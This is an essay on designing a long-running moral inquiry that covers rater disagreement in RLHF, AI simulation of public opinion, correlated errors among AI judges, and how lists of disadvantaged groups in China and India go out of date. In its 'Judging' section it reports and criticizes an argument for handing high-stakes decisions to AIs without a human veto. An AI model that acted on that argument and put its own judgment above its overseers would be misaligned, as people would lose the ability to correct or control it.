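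Before a long reflection made an irreversible choice, it would make sense to require all three records from each starting group. If a majority report and a critical reading still disagreed, the organizers should delay the choice if they can and look for evidence that would help decide between them, rather than declare that one side has the true standpoint. In the opening example, they could have independent assessors watch care workers and untrained volunteers try to calm a frightened man with dementia. If the volunteers did much worse, the 60% would have a good reason to reconsider without anyone telling them what they really thought.

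## Using AI to collect, simulate and judge moral views

The people running an inquiry that had to give every starting group a majority report, minority reports and a critical reading would soon turn to AI for help. In the inquiry into frail parents, a language model could interview care workers and sort their answers. It could also answer in their place, which would be much cheaper, or decide who is right about what children owe their parents. AI has the least authority over the outcome when it collects views and the most when it judges them, so a good argument for letting it collect views may not justify letting it judge them.

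### Collecting

Developers already collect moral views on a large scale when they train language models. Their usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, divide into three steps:

1. People compare answers that the model has produced for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
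3. Developers adjust the original model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

The choice of raters affects the result. In early work, half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and 68% of Anthropic's were white. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) add in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters who like short, simple answers to scientific questions can teach a model to mislead. A rater's choice also doesn't reveal the reason for it. In an example from Arzberger and colleagues, a rater under acute stress prefers a sympathetic answer to a practical one, and the resulting model offers sympathy to people who need advice.

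#### Where disagreement disappears

Raters in the studies that Arzberger and colleagues cite agree with one another only 63% to 77% of the time. A reward model can record such a split, but the last step of training may remove it. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A standard reward model fits this by scoring A higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Developers then look for the model with the best scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to produce A or B, the best compromise favors A by odds of

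e^(0.85/β) to 1

where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 1, the trained model would produce A 70% of the time, which matches the raters. With β at 0.1, a common choice, it would produce A about 99.98% of the time. The 30% who preferred B would have almost no influence on the answers that users see, although nobody decided that they were wrong.

People who give the same rating may disagree too. Arzberger and colleagues point out that people can interpret a value differently, pursue it by different means, or rank it differently against other values. Two care workers might both rate a policy as unfair, one because it hurts the poorest workers and the other because hospital assistants earn more for similar tasks. A single score can't distinguish these complaints, which call for different remedies.

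In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers discard disagreement among raters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. People who rated the same answer differed about 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven small models to be less toxic, using five methods of handling the differences in ratings.

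| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than following the majority. This is decent evidence that discarding ratings wastes information, but weaker evidence that this information came from minorities. Averaging did almost as well as keeping everything, though an average doesn't show who disagreed. The rule that required full agreement must also have thrown out most of the data, so it may have failed for lack of examples.

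Another result shows how hard it is to check such systems from outside. Ali and colleagues trained some models on White participants' ratings and others on Black participants' ratings. The language model GPT-4o-mini, whose scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, scored the models trained on White participants' ratings higher for emotional awareness. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants had, so perhaps their more generous ratings gave the models less to correct. Or perhaps GPT-4o-mini's scoring fits White raters' idea of emotional awareness better. Asking both groups to rate the trained models' answers would help to separate these explanations.

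#### When to keep it

Not every disagreement is worth keeping, since some raters misread the question. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement is most useful when a task is complex, uncertain or dependent on knowledge that comes from a particular situation, and they include tasks that have correct answers. For example, one evaluator may see that a dataset poses a privacy risk because she knows of another dataset that would reveal people's identities if the two were combined. If the other evaluators miss the risk, a majority vote removes the most important finding.

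They recommend collecting raters' reasons along with their ratings. A judgment deserves less weight if the reason for it is fallacious, and a conclusion has better support when several people reach it from different evidence than when they all rely on the same evidence. The raters should also be able to respond to one another, because people get no chance to defend their opinions when these are collected separately and added up. The raters don't have to be neutral, since González Barman and colleagues argue that feedback from people who each take a clear side can make a model's answers more balanced.

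Recruiting more raters from a marginalized group may not be enough. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn that if these raters have had no chance to develop a standpoint, developers will miss what a standpoint could contribute and be falsely confident that they have included it. They suggest working with community leaders and advocacy organizations. That would help with the critical reading of a group's views, but an inquiry would still need a poll to check whether the leaders speak for the members.

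#### Asking raters about themselves

*Label from Somewhere* asks raters to examine how their position affects their ratings. The researchers recruited 30 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research tasks. Participants named their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how these had affected their lives. Then they rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. They highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, linked each to parts of their identity and explained the connection. The task took 32 minutes on average, and five participants later gave interviews.

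One woman connected her gender with the job advertisement and her ethnicity with the one for beauty products. A fixed demographic label would not have captured this difference. Another woman first called the job advertisement very fair, then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual speakers. A promise of "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" made a third woman feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin, while a fourth took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough.

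Some participants found the exercise upsetting. One man recalled painful childhood experiences of assimilation, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Others wrote very little, including one man who wrote only "Women" as his explanation.

The study had no comparison group that read the texts twice, so it can't show that thinking about identity, rather than rereading, changed people's minds. The researchers had also chosen texts full of cues about fairness and told participants to look for connections with their identity, so participants were likely to find some.

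The exercise is incomplete as a version of strong reflexivity because it mostly examines the people with the least control over the system. The researchers do describe themselves as academics, most of them white, who don't depend on this kind of work for their income. But the participants couldn't replace the texts or reject the definition of fairness. A ministry that copied the design would have to let care workers do both. If the achievement thesis is right, reflecting alone for half an hour doesn't produce a standpoint either.

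#### STELA and the Habermas Machine

Two projects from 2024 went beyond separate ratings. For STELA, Stevie Bergman, Nahema Marchal and colleagues held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States about how language models should behave. Fazelpour and Fleisher count it among the promising attempts to develop rules for AI through structured discussion. A discussion fits Harding's advice better than a rating task because people can raise concerns that no one had listed as options. But the researchers still chose the topic. Researchers who followed Harding would also ask these groups what else they wanted to discuss.

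The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, is designed to find common ground within a group. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes how one language model drafts statements on the group's behalf and another predicts how strongly the members would endorse each draft. The members criticize the result, and the system revises it. In a large British study, more than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the statements reflected dissenting views as well as the majority's.

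Volpe argues that optimizing the system for consensus may conflict with deliberation, since Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher it is named after, didn't think discussion should be organized to produce agreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a more modest aim of finding common ground, meaning propositions that people accept for the sake of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them. A statement of common ground can also describe what the group disagrees about, which makes a later vote or negotiation easier.

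Harding sees common ground as a source of problems because people who agree may share an assumption that none of them has questioned. Sons, daughters and officials might all agree that families should share care fairly without asking why daughters do most of it. The better a system is at finding statements that everyone accepts, the more likely it is to leave such assumptions unchallenged.

An inquiry could use similar technology for the opposite purpose. A model could read fifty thousand interviews, more than any human team could read in a reasonable time, and list what nearly everybody took for granted. Care workers could then decide which of these assumptions to challenge. The model would probably miss some assumptions that are equally common in the text it was trained on, so people should be able to add to the list.

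### Simulating

Even with a good mediator, participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to save them this effort by letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This still collects a care worker's views as long as her representative only repeats what she has told it, but the representative has to guess her views once the discussion reaches a subject she never mentioned.

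#### Why a simulation isn't testimony

When a care worker tells an inquiry that her employer gets advance warning of inspections, she vouches for something she has seen. Investigators can ask how she knows, and she can correct or withdraw her statement. A model told to answer as a care worker has never done the job. It produces text that is likely given what people have written, and much of the writing about care workers is by people who aren't care workers themselves. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes such output as assertion without an asserter, because nobody can hold the model to account for it.

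Better accuracy wouldn't solve this problem. Even an exact simulation of a care worker's answer wouldn't give her any say in the inquiry, just as an exact forecast of an election doesn't replace the vote.

Simulation is also poorly suited to finding the questions a society hasn't yet asked, which are what Harding wants most. Before activists named sexual harassment, a model trained on everything in print would have had little material for producing Carmita Wood's complaint. It might have combined scattered remarks into something similar, but an official would have had no reason to pick that answer from hundreds of others.

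#### How accurate simulations are

Models often come close to a population's average opinion. But *Population Fidelity* (2026) cites research showing that they miss much of the variation within the population, and that the groups they favor vary arbitrarily by model and topic.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares models' answers with American polling data. Replacing the whole demographic identity in the prompt moved the answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably in the right direction. For example, an estimate that was 20 percentage points off would typically move by less than half a point. The results were weakest for race.

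*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) finds that models exaggerate how closely people's attitudes follow their political views. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among people in a long-running American survey, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for models. In apparent contrast, *Necessary for What?* (2026) finds that models make groups look more alike than they are. They preserve differences in circumstances but shrink or even reverse differences in attitudes, especially between religious groups and between ethnic groups.

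These findings don't have to conflict. Suppose two equally large groups answer a question on a scale from 0 to 100. Among real people, the groups average 60 and 40, and individuals within each group vary with a standard deviation of 30. Group membership then explains

10² / (10² + 30²) = 10%

of the variation. Suppose a model's answers average 52 and 48, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 within each group. Now membership explains

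2² / (2² + 1.5²) = 64%

of it. The model has shrunk the gap between the groups from 20 points to 4 and also made membership look over six times as important, because its simulated people hardly differ from other members of their own group. The studies used different models and questions, so this may not be the whole explanation.

Losing the variation within a group would especially harm minority reports. A simulation of 101 care workers might produce 101 versions of the typical care worker and none who lives in a client's home. Describing people in more detail may not help much, since *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) estimates that models can handle only one to two dimensions of an intersectional identity. A prompt about an elderly migrant woman who works nights could therefore get an answer that reflects only her age.

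Models do much better when they start with information from real people. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model two-hour interviews with survey participants. The model then predicted each participant's answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the model would get 68% right. But someone has to interview each person first, so the inquiry would already have two hours of that person's own words.

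Some evidence also suggests that models can learn more than a community's past opinions. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, adapted models to Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers and to American conservatives and liberals on Twitter. They then suppressed the models' knowledge of particular events and prompted them with descriptions of those events. The models still reacted much as the communities had. For instance, those adapted to the Russian bloggers tended to dispute a report or suggest another cause, while those adapted to the Ukrainian bloggers more often demanded evidence or suspended judgment.

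This counts against the view that such models only recite. But Gerard and colleagues studied people who constantly post their opinions, and care workers without residence permits have good reasons not to post theirs. The researchers also sorted responses into a few broad types. A model can predict that a community will be suspicious without being able to predict what a particular member would say.

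#### What simulation can still do

*Readable, Faithful, Used* lists some legitimate uses of simulation, including designing pilot surveys and checking which people a survey fails to reach. It also warns that simulation could manufacture what looks like representative public opinion. A ministry that wanted cheaper care could keep rewording its prompts until the simulated care workers approved.

An inquiry could safely use simulation to suggest questions if real people check them. For example, care workers would first write their own list of questions. A model would then generate forty more that a care worker might ask, and the care workers would strike out the silly ones and adopt any they liked. Showing them the model's list first would save time, but it might steer them toward what other people already expect them to care about.

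The organizers could also compare the two lists to measure how much the model misses. If care workers had written 30 questions they considered important, and the model's 40 included only 18 of them, an inquiry that relied on the model would have missed 12 important questions. The organizers could repeat the comparison with each starting group. The model would probably do worst with groups that have written the least about themselves, and those are often the groups an inquiry most needs to hear from.

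### Judging

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually hand over most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments.

Much of the argument rests on humanity's moral record. Nearly every past society oppressed people, fought unnecessary wars or tortured prisoners, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious error. Bentham's Bulldog thinks our treatment of wild animals may be one current error, and our treatment of digital minds may be a much larger one in the future. Developers could make AIs more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. These AIs could then resolve questions on which nearly all the future's value might depend, such as whether it is good to create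 enormous numbers of barely happy people.

Bentham's Bulldog argues against having AIs advise and people decide, because people would ignore the advice when it mattered most. For example, many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. Bentham's Bulldog compares letting people veto a wiser AI's decisions to letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. Tam's account of British abolition gives some support to the claim that people would ignore advice, since she thinks that many Britons knew slavery was wrong long before they acted.

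The essay doesn't propose handing over power to current systems. It sets these conditions:

- strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other goals
- skill in philosophy
- willingness to revise their values rather than lock them in
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons
- enough intelligence for the decisions they would make
- a record of good decisions on less important matters

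If people handed power to AIs early, a legal process should let them take it back. To stop one company from promoting its own interests, governments could require AIs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan. People might also keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with more distant resources.

This argument partly resembles Harding's, because it starts with beings whom powerful people ignore in order to find out what the powerful have missed. Wild animals can't answer surveys or organize politically, so someone else has to ask the questions that start from their lives, and an AI might do this well.

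But the essay's test of philosophical skill would worry her. Bentham's Bulldog suggests designing benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. If the philosophers share a mistaken assumption, an AI that shares it may seem wise to them, and one that rejects it may seem confused. A beginner can tell that Carlsen is better at chess because he wins, but there is no such result to check in moral questions, and the essay leaves most of this difficulty to a sequel.

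The argument from speed also has less force for a long reflection. Bentham's Bulldog is thinking partly of an intelligence explosion, in which decisions might have to come faster than people can make them. A long reflection begins after humanity is safe from catastrophe, when decisions can usually wait.

#### Examining an AI inquirer

Strong reflexivity would require explaining the AI's moral beliefs in the same way as anyone else's. The philosopher Neuman argues that language models offer a view from everywhere, because they represent many social identities without living any of them. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that a model's text always comes from somewhere. Companies select and filter the training text, hire particular raters, write rules for the model's behavior and add instructions for each product. The user's words then also influence the result.

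Each layer can have unintended effects. Developers filtered one widely used collection of web text to remove harmful content, but also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. In another case that Murray-Rust and colleagues cite, the framing of the questions explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a test of political views. Users may not notice these effects, because they tend to trust language models more than is warranted.

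Murray-Rust and colleagues also observe that disclosures about the people behind a model mostly concern those in weaker positions, such as raters and users, while the companies describe their values in abstract terms. Under Harding's requirement, the inquiry would instead look most closely at the executives and staff who chose the training text and wrote the rules, and at what they stood to gain from the answers.

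A model's own explanation of its moral belief wouldn't be enough, because the same training produced both. A better test would change one layer at a time. Researchers could train versions of a model on different groups' ratings, as Ali and colleagues did, and ask each version what children owe their parents. If the answer changed with the raters, researchers would know that it depended on whose ratings were used. People from the starting groups should help choose the changes, since they may suspect a cause that the developers haven't considered.

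It is easier to test how background shapes moral judgments in AI than in people, because researchers can train different versions of a model and compare their answers, while nobody can raise a judge again with different parents to see whether her rulings change. But even an answer that stays the same in every version may depend on an assumption common to all the training text. Disclosure also wouldn't give a model a marginalized standpoint, at least if reaching one takes shared experience and struggle, because models, as Murray-Rust and colleagues put it, "have only read".

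#### Agreement among copies

If 99% of a million copies of an AI inquirer agreed, that would mean little, because the copies would all have the same biases.

A standard formula estimates how much independent evidence a panel provides. If there are n judges and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 for nine language models, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items out of 1,000, although independent judges would have made fewer than one such unanimous mistake. Adding models with the same correlation could never raise the panel's value above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 judges. For copies of a single model, the correlation might be 0.95, and a million copies would then be worth 1.05 judges.

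Using different models helps, but they still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point of training didn't eliminate these errors.

This weakens the proposal to require agreement among three companies' AIs. At the correlations in these two studies, three models would be equivalent to only 1.7 to 2.1 independent judges. The rule could still serve its main purpose, which was to keep one company from slipping its own interests into a plan. It would be much less useful for catching a moral error that all three models had learned from similar text. Nobody has measured the correlation for hard moral questions, because that would require knowing the answers, so it would be rash to assume it is lower.

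The organizers of an inquiry should therefore treat an AI's moral verdict as they would an unfamiliar objection from a care worker. They should take it seriously and answer it, even when they dislike it, but they shouldn't act on it merely because of its source. If Bentham's Bulldog is right, they will sometimes reject good advice as a result. In a long reflection, they can usually reconsider that advice later, whereas a trusted AI might make an irreversible mistake.

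### Dividing the work

People and AI could share the work as follows.

| Stage | What AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the agenda | Suggests further questions once people have written their own | Starting groups write the first questions and accept or reject the suggestions |
| Interviewing | Interviews, transcribes and translates | Choose the topics, and provide a human interviewer for anyone who wants one |
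| Sorting answers | Groups similar answers, with links to the original words | Participants correct the groups and restore anything missing |
| Arguing | Drafts objections and lists assumptions that nobody has questioned | Answer the objections, change their minds or write minority reports |
| Deciding | Predicts consequences and points out errors | Decide, explain the decision publicly and reverse it if it goes wrong |

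Because AI could do most of the visible work under this arrangement, the organizers might not notice if it replaced the people it was supposed to help them hear. One sign would be quotations that nobody can trace to a person. Another would be an agenda whose questions all resemble something the model produced before the interviews began.

Disagreement that shrinks without explanation is a subtler sign. Suppose care workers are evenly divided in their original interviews, but the summary describes a broad consensus and the next summary mentions no dissenters. If no care worker says she changed her mind, the software has probably removed the disagreement. The organizers could check by having people read a random sample of interviews and write their own summary without seeing the AI's.

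The budget may give the clearest warning. If the number of "participants" rises each year while the amount paid to participants falls, someone has started counting simulations as people. Even if the organizers can show that the simulated answers matched last year's survey, care workers could have thought of something new since then, and the organizers would have to ask them to find out.

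## Keeping the procedure valid when hierarchies change

Suppose the inquiry into frail parents never ended. In its first year, the organizers chose home care workers as a starting group because they earned little and had no say in policy. Forty years later, there are many more old people, care workers are scarce, and their union can shut down hospitals. A former care worker runs the inquiry. If the first questions still come from care workers' lives, the inquiry starts from one of the most powerful occupations in the country, while families who can't afford care workers' rates may not be among the starting groups.

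A list of starting groups describes a society at one time. A single study usually ends before the list becomes outdated, but a long reflection might last for centuries. In that time, groups on the list may gain power, other groups may become the most marginalized, or marginality may largely end. Critics can fairly object that a procedure with a fixed list would eventually favor the wrong people while its results were still called objective.

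### When a starting group gains power

Standpoint theorists accept that a group can lose its advantage. Milanovich points out that when Dorothy Smith wrote about "women's perspective" in 1974, the phrase referred to the division of work and the social expectations that women in the United States faced. Today it refers to different conditions, so nobody can assume that Smith's conclusions still hold.

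Gains are usually partial, though. Hundleby reports that women who enter law and medicine often work in areas connected with family and community, which have lower status than corporate law. She also reports that new forms of marginalization tend to accompany a group's progress. Reviewers therefore have to ask which members have gained power, and over what.

A care worker who becomes head of the inquiry doesn't forget what she learned. If she and her colleagues achieved a standpoint, she can still explain and teach it. But she understands care work as it was when she did it. She may know exactly how low pay affected families thirty years ago but not how new scheduling software affects a night shift. The inquiry should keep using her knowledge but go to someone else for its first questions.

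How quickly a group loses its advantage also depends on where the advantage came from. Care workers who see what happens at night will still see it after a pay rise, but an advantage that exists only because other people refuse to listen is easier to lose.

### Wu's model of an ignored group

Wu (2022), in *Epistemic Advantage on the Margin*, uses computer simulations to study an advantage of this fragile kind. Between 3 and 18 people have to find out which of two options works better. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds slightly more often, but people know only that it is either slightly better than A or worse by the same amount. They start with random degrees of confidence in B, and then repeat three steps:

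1. Each person tries the option that currently seems better to them, one or more times.
2. Everyone shares their results.
3. Members of the marginalized group update their confidence on everybody's results, using Bayes' rule. Members of the dominant group use only their own group's results.

Everyone already knows A's success rate, so learning stops if they all give up on B. This can happen through bad luck. Suppose B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and someone is 55% confident that B is the better option. A single failure lowers her confidence to 45%. She switches to A and never tries B again unless somebody else's results change her mind.

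In a community where everyone listens to everyone, a few early failures can lead everyone to give up on B, the better option. Members of a dominant group that ignores others see fewer results, so they take longer to settle on an option. While some of them continue to try B, the marginalized group can learn from their results and return to B if it gave up too early. In the main version of Wu's model, the marginalized group settled on the better option more often and faster than the dominant group.

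Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, studies a related version in which nobody knows either option's success rate beforehand. The better option succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49%, and twelve people each try one option once per round. The table shows how often each group ended up preferring the better option, with the last two columns calculated from Wu's figures.

| Size of the ignored group | Ignored group | Other group | Everyone right | Average member |
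| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third of the community | 61% | 57% | 57% | 58% |
| Half | 63% | 56% | 56% | 60% |
| Two thirds | 67% | 55% | 55% | 63% |
| No group ignored | – | – | 58% | 58% |

Wu concludes that the community as a whole does worse when one group ignores the other. The chance that everyone gets the right answer does fall, from 58% to between 55% and 57%, but the average member does at least as well as before because the ignored group gains more than the other group loses. When the dominant group makes an irreversible choice, the chance that everyone is right matters more than the average, because the ignored group's better beliefs don't affect the choice.

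When the two groups are the same size, they end up disagreeing in about 7% of cases, and in those cases the ignored group is always right. A disagreement in which the dominant group is right can't last, because the ignored group would see the dominant group's good results and eventually switch to the better option. So a lasting disagreement of this kind would be an excellent reason to side with the ignored group. But relying on the ignored group to catch every mistake would be rash, because the dominant group is wrong in 44% of cases and both groups are wrong in 37%.

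#### What happens when people start to listen

In another version, members of the dominant group discount the marginalized group's results but don't ignore them completely. Even if they give those results only a little weight, both groups always reach the same final answer. The marginalized group gets there sooner but is no longer more accurate.

An inquiry that makes officials listen to care workers would remove any advantage in knowledge that care workers have because officials don't listen to them. That would be a success, because the officials would learn more. But the organizers could no longer cite the advantage as a reason to start from care workers. They would need a different reason, such as that care workers still do work nobody else sees, or that the arrangement still works badly for them.

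Wu rejects the idea of deliberately ignoring a group and asking for its conclusions at the end, because this would be unjust and the community as a whole would learn less reliably. In a reply to Wu's post *Modeling Injustice in Epistemic Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman agrees and adds that there are ways to get the same benefit without marginalizing anyone.

One way is for the groups to work apart at first and then compare their results. In Wu's simulations, two groups of six that exchange no evidence are each right 56% of the time. The chance that at least one of them is right is

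1 − 0.44² = 81%

If further tests always settled their disagreements correctly, the two groups would both end up right 81% of the time, compared with 58% if they had shared everything from the start. Nobody has tests that good for moral questions, so the gain would be smaller, but it is still a reason to let care workers, families and officials each finish a first draft before they read one another's.

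A group that gains power may also try to keep its advantage. Wu observes that a company that reads public research but publishes none of its own has the same position in the network as the ignored group. A powerful care workers' union could likewise read the ministry's evidence and withhold its own. With two equal groups, this would raise the union's chance of being right from 58% to 63% and lower the ministry's to 56%. If the ministry then withheld its evidence too, both would be at 56%. An inquiry should therefore require its starting groups to share their evidence once the first drafts are finished, except where sharing would expose someone to harm.

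#### What the model leaves out

Wu points out that the model has only two groups and that nobody belongs to both. Everyone in the model also faces the same problem, whereas in real life, for example, the police may treat two groups very differently. The marginalized group must also have access to the dominant group's results, which Zollman notes it often lacks when people have been shut out of education. In versions where people mostly exchanged results within their own group, the marginalized group was still right more often, but it was usually slower unless its members had more sources of information than the dominant group's did.

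Wu also tested a second kind of model, in which people search among about a million solutions. The group that withheld its solutions did better than the group that shared. It also did better than a community in which everyone shared, but only in a little more than half of the settings, so that part of the result is less secure.

For moral inquiry, the model's biggest gap is that both options are given from the beginning. The simulated agents can't ask why there are only two, or whether success is the right thing to measure. Harding values marginalized lives mainly as sources of such questions, so the model can't show whether that benefit also disappears when people start to listen.

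### Inherited class labels in China

The government of Mao Zedong's China gave disadvantaged people official priority, then kept the same list of who counted as disadvantaged for thirty years. *The Impact of Class Labels on Life Chances in China* (Treiman and Walder, 2018) describes how officials in the early 1950s gave every family a label based on what it had lived on in the three years before the Communists took power in 1949 and on the politics of the head of the household. Families of workers, poor peasants and revolutionaries were to have preference in education, jobs and admission to the Communist Party, while families of landlords, capitalists and supporters of the defeated Nationalists were to face discrimination.

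Children inherited their father's label. A child of "landlords" had that label even if the state had taken the family's land before the child was born and the child grew up in dire poverty. Many revolutionaries became senior officials, and their children counted as "revolutionary" despite a privileged upbringing. Wemheuer (2019), in *Chinese Society under Mao*, adds that in some rural areas the son of a "rich peasant" could receive his parents' label even if he was born after land reform had abolished the old property relations.

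In a 1996 survey of 6,090 adults, Treiman and Walder found that the labels had strongly affected people's prospects and that the effects lasted at least into the mid-1990s. The government removed the stigma from many "bad" labels in 1979, but pupils registering for middle school still had to report their family's label until 1987.

The labels also favored people with political connections. Among people with a "revolutionary" label, 78% had a father in the Communist Party, compared with 13% of those with a worker or poor peasant label. Some of this gap exists by definition, since joining the party before 1949 was one way to earn the label. But the gap still shows how the best places on a list meant partly to help the disadvantaged can go to people close to those who wrote it.

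Leaders could have dropped the labels much sooner. The Soviet Union used similar labels in the 1920s, found them unworkable, and had essentially abandoned them by the mid-1930s. In China, families could petition to change their label, but Wemheuer reports that officials rarely agreed. People with favorable labels used the official language of class in disputes over resources, so they had a reason to defend the system. Anyone who challenged a label had to appeal to the party, which had assigned it and also decided who could enter a university or the army.

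An inquiry's list would be far less dangerous if it only determined where the first questions came from. The Chinese case is still a good reason to define a starting group by what its members do or undergo now. A person can leave the category "people who work in other people's homes for pay," and a care worker's grandson who becomes a judge would not be in it.

### India's lists and their revision

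Some disadvantages, such as those of caste, pass from parents to children. India's constitution of 1950 provides for lists of Scheduled Castes, most of them groups that other Hindus had treated as untouchable. Governments also keep lists of Other Backward Classes, a much broader category of socially and educationally disadvantaged groups. In 1990, the national government decided to reserve 27% of its jobs for Other Backward Classes.

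India's Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1992, in *Indra Sawhney v. Union of India*, but required two safeguards. The government had to exclude the "creamy layer", the better-off members of the listed groups. It also had to set up a permanent body to consider requests for inclusion and complaints that groups had been wrongly included or left out. A 1993 law created this body, the National Commission for Backward Classes. Until Parliament repealed it in 2018, the law also required the government to revise its lists every ten years, removing groups that were no longer backward and adding new ones.

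The government excluded the children of senior officials and set an income ceiling for many other families. It promised to adjust the ceiling for inflation every three years but did so only four times between 1993 and 2017, which shows that even a rule for keeping a list current can go out of date.

It has been much easier to add groups to India's lists of backward classes than to remove them. In 2015, India's Supreme Court struck down the government's decision to add the Jats, a large and politically organized farming caste, in nine states. The judges objected that the government had relied on old data, and observed that groups had joined the lists over the years and hardly any had left.

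This isn't surprising, because if a hundred equal groups share a benefit and one leaves, each of the others gains about 1%, while the group that leaves loses its whole share. That group will fight hard to stay, and hardly anyone has much reason to demand its removal. The lists may also hide large differences between their members. In 2018, Indian newspapers reported a government commission's finding that about a quarter of the castes on the national list of Other Backward Classes had received 97% of the jobs and places in education.

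Excluding the creamy layer is probably the most useful of these rules for a moral inquiry. Care workers could remain a starting group after some of them had become managers or union leaders, but the questions would come from those still doing the work. However, the excluded members may be the ones with the time and training to develop a standpoint. The inquiry could let them teach and organize but not choose the questions.

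### New groups at the bottom

While Chinese officials were enforcing class labels, the government was building another hierarchy based on registration. By 1958, it had registered almost everyone in the areas where the Han majority lived as either agricultural or non-agricultural. City people could buy cheap food with ration cards, and most got housing and welfare through their workplaces. Peasants, almost 80% of the population, had to sell their surplus to the state at low prices and got little help in return. Wemheuer argues that this division mattered more than class for access to basic goods, so that a "capitalist" in Beijing ate better than a "poor peasant" in central China.

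A Chinese inquiry that started from its official list would rightly have included poor peasants, but the list's reason for including them was outdated. Organizers who relied on it would have asked what landlords had done to the peasants, and might never have asked who was taking their grain now. An entry can therefore become outdated even when the group is still at the bottom. To catch this, the inquiry should record the arrangement that harms each group and who benefits from it, and check whether both are still accurate.

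The class labels also created a new group at the bottom, the children of former landlords. An inquiry might do something similar on a smaller scale. If it described elders in a religious community as people who dominate their daughters, officials might treat every elder as a suspect long after the community had changed.

Other hierarchies would come from running the inquiry. After twenty years, the care workers on its panels might be professional representatives who had done no care work since their appointment. Staff who controlled the AI system that sorted the interviews would have more influence than anyone interviewed. Ambitious outsiders might also acquire the right background. Wemheuer describes how the state sent Ye Weili, the daughter of two party officials, from Beijing to a poor village in 1968. Four years later she won a university place, helped by a new and more favorable classification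 as a "peasant". She had done real farm work and hadn't chosen to go, but a family of officials that understood the rules could have arranged the same thing.

The inquiry should therefore regularly start from the lives of people below it in the hierarchy, including its translators and transcribers, the people who rate answers for its AI system, and groups whose appeals it has rejected. They are well placed to question what the inquiry has come to take for granted, but the organizers have an obvious motive not to consult them.

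### Rules for revising the list

Suppose each entry on the list has a 2% chance per year of becoming outdated. After t years, the expected share of outdated entries is

1 − 0.98^t

At 2% per year, 18% of the entries would be outdated after 10 years, 64% after 50 and 98% after 200. The 2% is only an illustration, and real changes often come in bursts, as when land reform overturned China's property relations within a few years. But even at 0.5% per year, 63% of the entries would be outdated after 200 years. A ministry that finished its inquiry in three years could reasonably ignore the problem, but a long reflection that never revised its list would end up with mostly outdated entries.

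The organizers could review the list on fixed dates, reopen an entry when evidence suggests a change, or let anyone challenge the list at any time.

| Rule | What it catches best | What it tends to miss | How people could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed review dates | Slow changes that nobody campaigns about | Sudden changes between reviews | Turn the review into a formality |
| Reviews triggered by evidence | Sudden changes in something that officials measure | Hierarchies that nobody measures | Control the statistics |
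| Standing challenge | Groups and arrangements that officials hadn't considered | Groups too weak or frightened to complain | Flood the inquiry with challenges |

A review every ten years would work well if it corrected every outdated entry. The outdated share would climb to 18% just before each review and average about 9%. But the groups on the list have reason to resist corrections. If they could block nine out of ten, the outdated share would eventually be 69% just before each review and 62% just after. The reviews would still take place on schedule, and the organizers could cite them as proof that the list was current.

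Evidence can prompt a review much sooner. For example, the inquiry could reopen the entry for care workers when their pay passes the national median. But such signals are often wrong. Suppose a list has 100 entries, of which two become outdated in a year, and the signal detects 80% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It will flag six or seven entries, and only about a quarter of them will be outdated. A signal should therefore lead to an investigation and never to automatic removal.

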